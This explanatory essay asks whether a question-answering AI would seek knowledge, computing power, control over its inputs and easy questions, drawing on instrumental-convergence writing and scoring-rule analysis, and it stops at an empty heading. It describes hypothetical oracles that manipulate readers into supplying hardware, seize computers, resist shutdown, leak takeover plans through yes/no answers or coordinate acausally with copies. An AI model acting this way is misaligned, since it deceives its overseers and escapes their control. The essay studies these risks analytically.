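# Would a question-answering AI seek knowledge, control and computing power? How to state and test the argument

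## Question-answering AI and the idea of instrumental convergence

A question-answering AI is an AI system whose only intended effect on the world is the answers it gives, which may be text, numbers or probabilities. Examples include a weather model that only issues forecasts and a program that takes a protein's chemical sequence and returns its shape. Writers on AI safety call a very capable system of this kind an *oracle*. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on a web forum about reasoning and AI, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

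A present-day language model that only chats is close to a question-answering AI, since it takes in text and returns text. Developers now also connect such models to tools for searching the web, running programs and operating other software, which let the models act on the world as well as describe it.

People have often proposed question-answering AI as a way to get the benefit of a very capable machine at lower risk, since the machine advises and a person decides what to do. A common reply is that a capable machine might still seek firsthand experience of the world, control over its inputs, more computing power and a narrow, easy range of questions, because these would help it answer better. This reply is a special case of instrumental convergence, an idea that writers on AI risk first developed for machines of every kind.

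*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the oracle proposal at length. It warns that a machine well beyond human intelligence would have great power to direct the future, and might direct it by flawed goals. Making such a machine safe in general had proved considerably harder than expected, so the paper considers the narrower case of a machine that can only answer questions. Such a machine has fewer ways to do damage if its goals are wrong, and the paper concludes that it "might be safer than unrestricted AI", though still potentially dangerous. Its answers affect the world by changing what the people who read them do. According to LessWrong, the problems the paper discusses include how the machine might manipulate the people who question it, which questions are safe to ask, and how to measure its accuracy.

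The word "intended" in the definition matters because every computer affects the world in ways other than through its answers. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on AI risk, discussed the suggestion that designers could give an AI the goal of having no effect except by talking to its programmers. He pointed out that even a spinning hard drive has a minute gravitational effect on objects outside the room, so a machine with that goal would fail whatever it did. "It only answers questions" describes what the designers want from the system, and they still have to work out how to build one that fits that description.

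### Final and instrumental goals

Here, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company or possibly a machine. A final goal is one that an agent seeks for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it seeks as a means to another goal. For example, filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for nearly everyone who does it. People who file want very different things from life, but trouble with the tax office would interfere with most of those things. Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different final goals would likewise share many instrumental goals.

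The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out an early version of the claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using a chess-playing robot as his example because it sounds harmless. In a talk on the paper, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he predicted that unless its builders were very careful, such a robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources, even though nobody had programmed it to do so. He later reduced the reasoning to one-line conditionals in Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). If the goal is to play good chess and more resources would help, the robot should try to get more resources. If better algorithms would help, it should try to improve its algorithms. If changing its goal would lead to less chess, it should resist the change.

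The reasoning in these conditionals stays the same if we replace chess with "answer questions correctly", so the argument about robots also applies to a machine that only answers questions.

The conditionals describe what a system *should* do, given its goal. Omohundro wanted a stronger conclusion, about what systems *will* do. The abstract he posted online in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) describes the drives as tendencies that will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" unless someone explicitly counteracts them. That phrase is a little misleading, because his argument starts from "goal-seeking systems" and so doesn't cover a machine that doesn't seek goals, however advanced it is. He argues that goal-seeking systems will try to improve themselves, and that self-improving systems will come to express their goals as a utility function, a rule that assigns each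 outcome a number for how good it is. His argument about resources likewise concerns a rational system that maximizes expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how probable each outcome is. Most goals need physical and computational resources, he wrote in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), and more resources usually allow a better outcome.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea more carefully. He disliked the word "drive", since it suggests an inner tug like hunger, and the tax return is his example of why: people file without feeling any urge to. He paired the idea with what he called the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, nobody can count on a very intelligent machine to adopt decent goals just by being intelligent.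 But one could still predict something about its conduct, because some instrumental goals serve almost any final goal. Bostrom discussed five:

- Self-preservation: an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by still being there. It need not value its survival for its own sake.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals. An agent that comes to want something else will stop working for what it wants now. There are exceptions. An agent might take on the goal of keeping its promises, for instance, so that others who can inspect its goals will trust it.
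- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and more information tend to improve decisions. An agent with reliable expert advice to hand may need little of either, and learning costs time and storage.
- Technological perfection: better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values. For a software agent this could mean faster algorithms. The cost of developing and learning the technology counts against it.
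- Resource acquisition: with mature technology, matter and energy can serve nearly any purpose, including the building of more computers. An agent without such technology, or one among rivals of similar power, may find that acquiring more is not worth the cost.

Bostrom cites a standard measure of the value of a piece of information, which is the expected result of the best decision made with it minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. In the idealized model, this value is never negative, and it is zero for a fact that will never change any decision. So the claim about seeking knowledge covers only useful knowledge, and what is useful varies with the goal and the situation.

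Bostrom's thesis has two parts. The first is that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The second, which he presents as an implication of the first, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The second part follows only if an agent notices what would help and chooses its actions on that basis. Bostrom thinks this becomes more likely as intelligence rises, other things being equal, and he mostly has in mind a hypothetical machine that reasons far better than any human. He adds that nobody should expect to foresee the particular steps such a machine would take. A program whose output would improve with more memory may still do nothing to get it, because no part of the program looks for ways to do so. The thesis does not settle whether training produces systems that do look.

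### The Riemann hypothesis story

The best-known illustration involving a machine with a purely intellectual goal is a story that people usually credit to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI Laboratory. Engineers build an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are spaced. The AI finds that its computers are too weak, so it takes over the rest of the world's computers. When these are also too few, it diverts the Earth's other resources into building more. In a larger version, the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the machine converts all the matter in the solar system and exterminates humanity in the process. That entry describes the idea only as one that "possibly originates" with Minsky, so the attribution is not firm.

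A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would harm nobody. In the story, all the harm comes from the means used to get it, which the modest goal does nothing to limit. Bostrom makes the same point with a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations, it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to remove threats to itself. It might cooperate with people while that yielded the most decimals, and stop once it expected to get more by destroying them.

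A machine can have reason to keep working on a question after finding the answer, even though the task seems limited compared with calculating the endless decimals of pi. Bostrom considers another goal that seems limited, making 32 paperclips. Once the 32 exist, an agent that maximizes expected utility can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking uses up nothing it cares about and no other action would add more. The same holds for a yes-or-no question, because a machine that is 99.9 percent sure of its answer could still become surer.

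The story depends heavily on the cost condition. If the machine has even a small reason to economize, such as a charge for each hour of computing, at some point another check is no longer worth it. The story also assumes that the machine has some means of seizing other people's computers and that it gives weight to nothing except the proof. As a thought experiment, it gives no evidence about how likely any of this is. It does establish that a goal of answering is not harmless by its nature, a narrower claim that I think is hard to dispute.

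### Whether answering already takes goals

Defenders of the oracle proposal can say that this argument doesn't apply to a machine that just answers questions, because it would not have goals. Yudkowsky reports that this is the most common opening remark from people who reinvent the proposal, and his essay is largely a reply to it.

He argues that the machine needs goals to decide how to think. A hard question has an enormous number of possible answers, nearly all of them wrong. To find a right one, the machine must have gathered relevant knowledge, extracted what was useful from its observations, and tried promising lines of reasoning. A very capable machine may also have had to improve its own code to get that far. A random arrangement of the computer's memory would do none of this, so something in the machine must be steering it powerfully toward a small target in a large space of possibilities.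 The goal of answering questions then leads to subgoals such as better methods, better code and more information.

He argues that people overlook this because they don't notice their own goals in easy cases. When someone asks the time and you reply "7:30", you have looked at a watch that you bought with money, by turning your head, a skill you learned as a curious infant. Yet it doesn't feel as if you wanted anything.

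The Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* gives the shortest version of the argument: few of the things a machine could believe are correct, so some process must select the correct ones, and that process has, by definition, the goal of selecting correct beliefs. This conclusion is safe but weak, because a spam filter also fits the description. The argument still needs to show that a machine that selects good answers would acquire resources in order to select better ones.

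Several people who commented on Yudkowsky's essay disputed that step. One of them, Shane, described a machine that takes in data, uses it to update a huge probability distribution, and halts. People learn from it by examining the distribution. He compared it to a file-compression program running on an absurdly large computer, and saw nothing in it that would try to obtain information or form subgoals. Yudkowsky replied that a predictor good enough to be called an oracle would have to search through arbitrary programs for ones that predict well. One of the programs it found might be a self-improving AI, or might work by breaking into other computers. Shane answered that he meant something much less open-ended, a fixed statistical method fed with a great deal of data, and he accepted that it might fall short of what Yudkowsky meant by an oracle. His machine looks safe partly because it does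 not search for new ways to think, and Yudkowsky doubted that a machine without that ability could answer the questions people want an oracle to answer.

Another commenter objected to calling the steps by which a question-answering system reaches an answer "subgoals", and preferred *subtasks*. In this commenter's view, even a powerful question-answering system need not have a goal at all. A toaster toasts because it can do nothing else, and no one needs to restrain it with a goal of toasting. Google's search engine is far more complicated, but it is also a special-purpose system, and its complexity alone does not show that it contains a general problem-solver. As the commenter draws the distinction, a system carries out a subtask because that step is built into it, and by default it does nothing until someone gives it an input, like a word processor or a web server. A system with a subgoal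 may look for any way to achieve it, including ways its designers never thought of.

Yudkowsky had expected a dispute over terms and thought it irrelevant, since the optimization "has to be there" whatever it is called. Both sides accept that finding hard answers takes a great deal of selection. They disagree about whether that selection stays among the operations the designers provided or extends to anything that would improve the answer, such as using the computer next door. Vladimir, a third commenter, who sided with Yudkowsky, guessed that a system crosses the line between the two when it models the world well enough to treat its own hardware and its surroundings as parts of one computation, so that computing outside its own hardware becomes just another way to compute. He called the guess inconclusive, and Shane granted that the line might be very thin. The commenter with the toaster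 added that observation may not settle the matter, because a device that can do only one thing may look the same from the outside as a general problem-solver whose goal limits it to one thing.

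## The four advantages and the objective they assume

The argument that a question-answering AI would seek knowledge, control, computing power and easy questions combines several claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others. Its steps are:

1. The system has an objective, which is a score for its answers.
2. Firsthand experience of the world, control over its inputs, more computing power, and a narrow and easy range of questions would each raise that score.
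3. The system can work out that they would.
4. It has some means of getting them, if only through what it writes in its answers.
5. It chooses its outputs by their expected effect on the score, and considers every route to a higher one.
6. Therefore, it will seek all four.

Writers on AI safety call a system that fits premise 5 a *consequentialist*. Even for such a system, the conclusion follows only where the gain exceeds the loss. An answer that persuades engineers to buy more hardware may be a poor answer to the question asked, in which case the system loses points now to gain points later.

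Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also split a larger argument into premises so that he could give each one a rough probability. His argument is about AI systems that permanently take power away from humanity, and it covers only systems that meet certain conditions. One is "agentic planning": the system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Another is "strategic awareness", which means that this model represents fairly accurately what the system would gain from power over people and its surroundings. Premises 3 and 5 here set similar conditions. To choose "get more computing power" as a plan, a system must represent itself as a program that does better with more of it. A system could know a great deal about computers without connecting that knowledge to its own choices.

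### Where the list comes from

No single well-known text seems to set out all four advantages together, and the list here combines points from several writers.

The claims about knowledge and computing power come from the general argument about instrumental goals. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) includes both claims and lists sensors as well as processors among the hardware that an AI would have reason to improve.

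The claim about easy questions comes specifically from discussions of oracles. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky briefly mentions an AI that fills the universe with tiny agents whose simple questions it can answer. The fullest list is in a reader's comment on *A Proof Against Oracle AI*, a March 2020 LessWrong post by the user aiiixiii. The commenter suggests that an oracle could use its answers to manipulate people into giving it more computing power, new data or easier questions. It might also bypass people and ask itself the easiest possible questions as fast as it can. Others on the forum add control over inputs, arguing that a system tasked with predicting a camera's images would do best by taking over the camera and making it show nothing forever.

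The commenter was trying to make sense of the post, but the post's own argument is different. It claims to prove that even an oracle much more limited than the one in *Thinking inside the box* is dangerous. This oracle can answer only yes or no, and the post defines it as a superintelligent agent that maximizes some function, φ. At first, the oracle answers every question correctly to win people's trust. At some point, it works out the best procedure for maximizing φ. Any finite procedure can be written as a string of 0s and 1s, so the oracle can convey it one digit at a time through its yes-or-no answers. The people who trust the oracle can't see where its plan leads, and they carry it out.

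The post is right that a yes-or-no limit only slows the flow of information. Spelling out a one-kilobyte program takes about 8,000 answers. But someone would have to ask the right 8,000 questions, and one reader doubted that anybody would ask "Is the first bit 1?" and then go on to the next bit. Another replied that a person who wanted a program for taking over the world might ask those questions on purpose, but in that case the harmful aim belongs to the person asking.

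The larger problem is that the post assumes the hostile aim it needs. φ could be any function, and the oracle begins "a strategic game against humans" once it has its plan. One reader asked how building the AI would have given it such an aim. The reply was that very few possible objectives match human interests, and that strong optimization magnifies small differences. This may be a reason to expect flawed objectives in general, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with the objective of answering correctly.

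The commenter's list offers an explanation. If φ is the number of questions the oracle answers correctly, then more computing power, more data and easier questions all raise φ, and the oracle has a motive to manipulate people. The proof is then a case of instrumental convergence and depends on the six steps above.

### Benefit, incentive, ability and disposition

People who say that an AI "would want" more computing power may mean any of four things. A system that forecasts river levels, for example, might have no gauge on the upper part of the river.

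- **Benefit:** a change would make the system's answers better. With a gauge upstream, its forecasts would be more accurate.
- **Incentive:** the change would raise the score that the system's objective counts. The gauge does this only if the score covers forecasts made after somebody installs it.
- **Ability:** the system has some means of bringing the change about. If its reports include a comments field that engineers read, the system could recommend a gauge there.
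- **Disposition:** the system would in fact try, given the incentive and the means. An ordinary forecasting program would leave the comments field blank.

A claim about benefit needs only a loose reading of premise 2, that the four things would make the answers better. A claim about incentive also needs premise 1, because the incentive depends on what the score counts. Premise 4 is the claim about ability. The argument supports a claim about disposition only if premises 3 and 5 also hold, because the system has to notice what would help and choose its outputs for that reason. A language model might instead ask for more computing power simply because its training text contains such requests.

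Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give exact definitions of two kinds of incentive. An *observation incentive* for some fact exists if seeing it before answering would have a positive value, by the measure of information that Bostrom cites. An *intervention incentive* on some variable X exists if the best achievable expected score is higher when the system can also set X. If π stands for a way of choosing answers, c for a way of setting X, and V for the expected score, the condition is

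max V(π, c) > max V(π),

where the left side takes the best combination of π and c and the right side takes the best π alone.

Neither definition requires the system to be able to see the fact or set the variable. In the paper's example, we may wish that gravity were weaker, but we can't do much about it. According to the paper, designers can also misjudge what a system can do, because their model of its situation is only approximate. For example, the right sequence of moves in a *Super Mario* game can make the game run arbitrary code.

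The paper's method is to draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, delete the arrows from observations that cannot improve the decision, and look for a path of arrows from X to the score. An intervention incentive on X is possible only if there is such a path, and even then the numbers determine whether the incentive exists. In the diagram for a question-answering system, there is a path from the state of the world to the score, because the state of the world helps to determine whether an answer is correct. The system can also affect the world, because people read the answer and act on it. If nobody reads the answer, the incentive remains but the system loses this way of acting on it.

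Other writers use "incentive" only when the system is able to act on it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) says that a system has an *instrumental control incentive* on X only if its decision can affect X and can raise its score by doing so. Its example is a program that recommends posts and is scored by the number of clicks. The posts can change users' opinions, and opinions affect what users click on, so the program may have an instrumental control incentive on opinions. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, explains the term as what the agent is "interested in and able to control". In the wider sense used here, a system can have an incentive it cannot act on.

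These definitions start from the best possible way of pursuing the objective. A trained system may do something else, so they don't settle what it is disposed to do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that Bostrom passes over this point too quickly. He divides Bostrom's thesis into *Goal Realization* (certain things would help) and *Goal Pursuit* (many agents would pursue them). He argues that the second does not follow from the first because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

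Premise 5 rules this out by assuming a system that weighs only its score. Thorstad's objection therefore gives a reason to ask whether any real system fits premise 5, but it doesn't show that the six-step argument is invalid. People who rely on the argument have to answer that question separately.

Thorstad also points out that Goal Pursuit leaves open how far an agent would go. He pursues money in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month, but very few people pursue total control over humanity. The word "seek" in the conclusion also covers both mild and extreme behavior. The forecasting system might recommend a gauge in its comments field, or it might exaggerate the danger of a flood so that a frightened town council buys ten. Both are ways of seeking firsthand experience, but only the second should alarm anyone. Supporting the more alarming conclusion would require showing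 that exaggerating raises the system's score overall, and that the system has no other goal that would stop it from exaggerating.

### Which score?

The incentives of a question-answering AI depend heavily on how its objective counts answers. Tarsney (2025) makes a related point about agents in general in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks the claim may have limited use for prediction, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without substantive information about its final goals. He thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

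Premise 1 only partly specifies a question-answering AI's goal. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none. The objective could still be the score on the present question, the total score over all future questions, or the average score per question. The table shows what each objective makes valuable.

| Change | Score on the present question | Total score | Average score |
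|---|---|---|---|
| Firsthand experience | Valuable if it bears on this question and comes before the answer is due | Valuable for every later question it bears on | Valuable for every later question it bears on |
| Control over inputs | Valuable only over what settles this question | Valuable for later questions too | Valuable for later questions too |
| More computing power | Valuable only if it comes before the answer is due | Valuable for later questions too | Valuable for later questions too |
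| Narrow, easy range of questions | No value, since the question is already fixed | Valuable, unless it means many fewer questions | Valuable |
| Staying in operation and getting more questions | No value after this question | Valuable | Valuable only if later answers would raise the average |

A made-up case shows how much the objective matters. Suppose a system scores one point for each correct answer and has a 90 percent chance of answering today's question correctly. It could instead write an answer that persuades its readers to buy it more hardware, but that answer would have only a 50 percent chance of being correct. The hardware would raise its accuracy on the next 1,000 questions from 70 to 80 percent. If only the present question counts, the persuasive answer lowers the system's expected score by 0.4 points. If the objective is the total score, the system loses 0.4 points today but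 gains 100 later, for a net gain of 99.6. If the objective is the average score over all 1,001 questions, the persuasive answer raises it by about 0.1.

Maximizing a total can also lead to different behavior than maximizing an average. A system that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly has a total of 90 and an average of 0.9. If it answers 600 of 1,000 correctly, its total is 600 but its average is only 0.6. A system that maximizes its total therefore has reason to keep running and to attract more questions, even if its accuracy falls. A system that maximizes its average gains nothing from volume as such, and may even do better by stopping. If it has answered its first ten questions correctly and expects to get 70 percent of the rest right, each further question lowers its expected average.

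Even a system that maximizes its total score benefits from more questions only if its answers earn more points than they lose. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues describes a scheme in which a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. A system that is right 60 percent of the time gains 0.2 points per question on average, and one that is right 40 percent of the time loses 0.2. Other scoring schemes give zero for a perfect answer and a penalty for any error. A system that maximizes the total of such scores can never gain from another question, so it would do best if people stopped asking.

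People who make the argument often don't say which objective they have in mind. The 2020 commenter wrote that the oracle's manipulation "increases the probability of a correctly answered question". Easier questions would do that, but answering them at top speed would not make any one answer more likely to be correct. Speed helps only if the objective adds up correct answers. The same is true of Yudkowsky's universe full of tiny agents with simple questions. Both stories depend on the objective being a total with a positive score per answer, and they don't carry over to an average.

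### Myopia and coordination between copies

An objective is *myopic* if it counts only the score on the present question. A trained system is myopic if it behaves as though only that score counted, and how to train such a system is a separate problem. The 2020 commenter called myopia the usual "ad hoc hack or patch" for an oracle that would otherwise manipulate future questions.

A myopic objective removes the incentive to get easier questions but leaves some of the others, to a degree that depends on the present question. If the question is what a stock's price will be in a week, extra knowledge or computing power can help only until the system answers. Influence over the price can help for the whole week, because the week's trading decides whether the answer was correct. If the question is the product of two numbers, nothing that happens afterwards can change the right answer, although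 someone could still tamper with the grading.

The time allowed for an answer matters too. One forum commenter imagined an oracle that begins its answer, waits until people have built a second, more powerful oracle that takes over the world, and then finishes. Because the first answer is still incomplete, the second oracle can help with it. The commenter suggested releasing only complete answers as a partial fix, but thought it risky for safety to depend on nobody reading an answer early.

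In an older forum exchange, one participant worried that an oracle would influence future questions so that it could answer them accurately. Another replied that the oracle's whole goal is to answer the current question, so it has no motive to influence later ones. If the oracle is myopic in this sense, the reply is correct about that oracle's own later questions. It would be false of an oracle that maximizes its total accuracy across all questions.

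Another reply was that many instances of the oracle might coordinate, each influencing events to make the others' predictions more accurate. The participant called this *acausal trade*, meaning cooperation without communication between agents that each expect the others to reason as they do. For example, an oracle that has to predict tomorrow's weather might suspect that other oracles exist and write a message that manipulates people into rewarding all of them. It would still care only about its own question, and would help the others because it expects them to do the same.

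This shows that a myopic objective does not rule out every motive for cooperation. But acausal trade requires much more than premise 5, since the oracle must also reason about other systems like itself and conclude that its own choice is a guide to theirs. Another commenter pointed out that the weather plan works only if the message takes effect before the oracle receives its score, which for tomorrow's weather may be a day away. Someone in the older exchange asked whether designers could rule out acausal trade altogether. One participant answered that they probably could in practice, though the matter was too poorly understood to say how. Another thought that the best current answer was no, although designers could make such trade much harder.

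## Knowledge and firsthand experience

A mathematical result called Good's theorem supports the claim that a question-answering AI would do better if it knew more. The theorem is named after I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds closely related earlier arguments in a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

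The theorem concerns someone who can either choose now or make a free observation first. Observing first can't have a lower expected score than choosing now, and it has a higher one if some possible result would change the choice. This is why the value of information, by the measure Bostrom cites, is never negative. For a question-answering AI, the choice is which answer to give.

### How the proof works

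Suppose an observation has several possible results. A system that looks before answering can pick the best answer for each result, while one that doesn't look must give the same answer whatever the result would have been. For each result, the best answer does at least as well as that fixed answer, because the system that looks could also have given the fixed answer. Looking therefore also does at least as well on average.

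In symbols, let P(E) be the probability of a result E, and let S(a | E) be the expected score of answer a if that result occurs. Then

Σ P(E) · max S(a | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) · S(a | E),

where each sum runs over the possible results and each maximum over the possible answers. The left side is the expected score of looking first, and the right side is the expected score of answering now. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to setting taxes. If a government wants the highest total income, choosing the best tax regime for each American state does at least as well as imposing one regime on the whole country.

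The theorem is about expected scores, so looking can still turn out badly. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely and plans to stay indoors. True information that it is not raining leads this person to go out, but it is windy, and the outing is worse than staying at home. The theorem still holds because the gains from looking, weighted by the decision-maker's own probabilities, are at least as large as such losses.

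The proof also needs several conditions:

- The information is free. Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities as costs.
- The system can ignore what it learns, and no answer loses value because the system learned it. A blog post, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A plot summary is free information, but it spoils the novel, and the reader cannot unlearn it.
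- Looking doesn't change the facts that decide which answer is correct. A system that has to predict whether a bank will fail might start a panic by questioning the bank's customers.
- The system revises its probabilities correctly and then chooses the answer with the highest expected score. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to evidence that is itself uncertain. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, argue that it does not extend to agents whose beliefs are too imprecise for exact probabilities.
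- The possible results exclude one another.

Ahmed and Salow show how much can depend on the last condition. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point to any of 60 positions. An observer can tell where the hand points only to within one position. If it points to 53, the observer learns only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so the observer wrongly concludes that the number is probably even. The observer makes the same kind of mistake at every position, so looking reduces the chance of correctly saying whether the number is odd or even from one half to zero.

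The proof doesn't apply here because "52, 53 or 54" and "51, 52 or 53" can both be true. Philosophers dispute whether perception ever works this way, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that the idea isn't obviously wrong. The exception probably matters less for a computer, which can store the exact reading from its camera and reason from that.

### A worked example

Suppose a system has to answer a yes-or-no question and gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none. Without more information, it should answer "yes", and its expected accuracy is 0.7.

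Now suppose the system can run a test that gives the right result 90 percent of the time, whichever answer is true. A result of "yes" would raise the probability of "yes" to about 0.95, and a result of "no" would lower it to about 0.21. The best answer is therefore the one the test indicates, and expected accuracy rises to 0.90.

The whole gain comes from cases where the test reads "no". In 27 percent of all cases, the system replaces a wrong "yes" with a correct "no". In 7 percent, it replaces a correct "yes" with a wrong "no". The net gain is 0.20 points, so the system benefits from the test if using it deducts less than that. If the deduction were 0.25 points, the system would do better to answer "yes" and skip the test.

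A test that is right only 60 percent of the time would leave the probability of "yes" at about 0.78 or 0.61, depending on the result. "Yes" remains the better answer either way, so the test doesn't help, and expected accuracy stays at 0.70. A single test that beats a coin toss would help here only if it were right more than 70 percent of the time. Several weak tests can still help when combined. With three independent tests that are each right 60 percent of the time, the system should switch to "no" if all three indicate "no", which raises its expected accuracy to 0.72.

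All of this assumes that the score counts only correct answers. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what happened. A common one is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the true answer, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. A perfect score is zero, and less confidence in the true answer gives a lower score. The rule is "proper", meaning a system gets the best expected score by stating its honest probability, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

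| Test | Probability of "yes" afterwards | Expected accuracy | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.88 bits |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.78 or 0.61 | 0.70 | −0.86 bits |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.95 or 0.21 | 0.90 | −0.43 bits |

The weak test never changes the best answer, but it improves the logarithmic score by about 0.02 bits because it changes the stated probability, and every such change affects the score under this rule. The same system facing the same question therefore has an incentive to get the weak test under the logarithmic rule but not under the other. Designers often have good reason to choose a proper rule, since it rewards honest probabilities, but the logarithmic score also gives a system some incentive to obtain almost any relevant information.

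Pettigrew describes a version of the theorem, due to the philosopher Graham Oddie, that concerns only the accuracy of beliefs, not the decisions they might guide. In this version, gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of one's probabilities and very often raises it. The result fits a forecasting system closely because the system's probabilities are its answers.

### What experiments add to reading

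The theorem applies equally to a library book and a laboratory experiment. To argue that a system would benefit from firsthand experience, one has to show that experience provides information that reading does not. The clearest case is a question about cause and effect.

Suppose a clinic has records of 200 patients with the same illness. Of the 100 who took a pill, 80 recovered. Of the 100 who did not, 40 recovered. Two explanations fit these records equally well. In one, the pill raises every patient's chance of recovery from 40 to 80 percent. In the other, the pill does nothing, but the 100 patients who took it all had mild cases, which clear up 80 percent of the time, and the other 100 all had severe cases, which clear up 40 percent of the time. Nobody recorded how severe each case was.

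A system with these records can say how often people who took the pill recovered. It can't say how many patients would recover if everyone took it, because the answer is 80 percent in one story and 60 percent in the other. A million more records of the same kind would not help, since they would look the same under both stories. An experiment in which a doctor tossed a coin to decide who got the pill would show which story is true. If the pill works, about 80 percent of the patients who got it would recover, compared with about 40 percent of the others. If it doesn't, about 60 percent of each group would recover. A system that thought the two stories equally likely could use this experiment to raise its expected accuracy on "Does the pill work?" from 0.5 to nearly 1.

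This is a good argument for experiments but a weaker one for firsthand experience. If doctors have already run the trial, the system can read the results. It might also find records that include how sick each patient was, or records from a month when the pharmacy ran short of pills and patients got them at random. Firsthand experience matters most where nobody has done the experiment, where the reports are unreliable, or where the question is about the system itself, such as how often its forecasts come true. Even then, it may not need to act, because it can learn its error rate by reading if someone sends it the outcomes of its past forecasts.

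### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) make a much broader case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Both work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase its reward. They argue that systems trained on human writing are running out of high-quality material, and that new theorems and scientific discoveries are by definition not in that material. They add that a system trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world by spirits, and one trained on human thought from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Without such testing, Silver and Sutton write, an AI becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

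Silver and Sutton's main example from recent language-based AI is AlphaProof, a program that writes mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 human proofs, then generated another hundred million by working with the proof-checking software. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton say it did better than approaches centered on human data.

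This is impressive, but we can't tell from it how much the experience itself contributed. Silver and Sutton's paper is an essay and reports no controlled comparison, such as one between the same program with and without its practice. AlphaProof's experience also wasn't firsthand experience of the world, since it all took place inside formal mathematics. The agent in Good's proof has probabilities that already respect every logical truth, so it would learn nothing from proving a theorem. A real program does learn from it, because it cannot work out all the consequences of what it knows. It learns through computation and not from new facts about the world, so AlphaProof is better evidence for the value of computing power than for the value of firsthand experience.

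Silver and Sutton note that earlier systems of this kind mastered games and simulations but not open-ended, real-world problems. They expect new methods to change that. They also point out that experience of the physical world takes time. A new drug still needs trials, however quickly an AI designs it, and they suggest that this delay may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself.

Their practical recommendation is perhaps the part of their argument that matters most for a question-answering AI. They want AI agents that act over long periods, observe the results, and pursue goals far in the future. They regard short exchanges, in which a system answers a user and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation, as a limit to overcome. If they are right about the benefits, developers have a reason to turn question-answering systems into agents, and could do so even if no system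 tried to get more experience. The essay is therefore evidence that experience of this kind is useful, but it gives little evidence about whether a system trained only to answer would seek it.

### Seeking information and being curious

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes seeking information from being curious. Human curiosity involves enjoying discovery, and often valuing knowledge for its own sake. The supplement argues that a capable AI could seek useful information without any such feeling, by estimating how much each piece would help.

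One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of a surprise. Someone who pokes at an odd patch of soil for no reason might find buried treasure. According to the supplement, a system could learn from past cases which oddities are usually worth investigating. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but investigate discolored soil only when that takes little effort. The system could adjust this policy for finding useful surprises as results came in.

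The supplement describes this kind of calculation as the most likely outcome for a superintelligent AI, but not a certain one. Language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and future AIs may investigate for reasons that are neither human curiosity nor pure calculation. These are predictions from general reasoning, and the supplement does not test them on trained systems.

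A system that seeks information as a strategy would behave differently from one that seeks it as a trait. If it wanted information only to raise its accuracy, it would give up nothing for the single 60 percent test above. A curious system might accept a penalty to get the test anyway, or keep investigating after the answer was settled. An evaluator could test for this by offering a system information that cannot improve its score and attaching a small penalty to it. The evaluator would need to know what the system's objective counts, because a system that maximizes the logarithmic score has a good reason to accept a small penalty for the 60 percent test.

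### When more knowledge is not worth seeking

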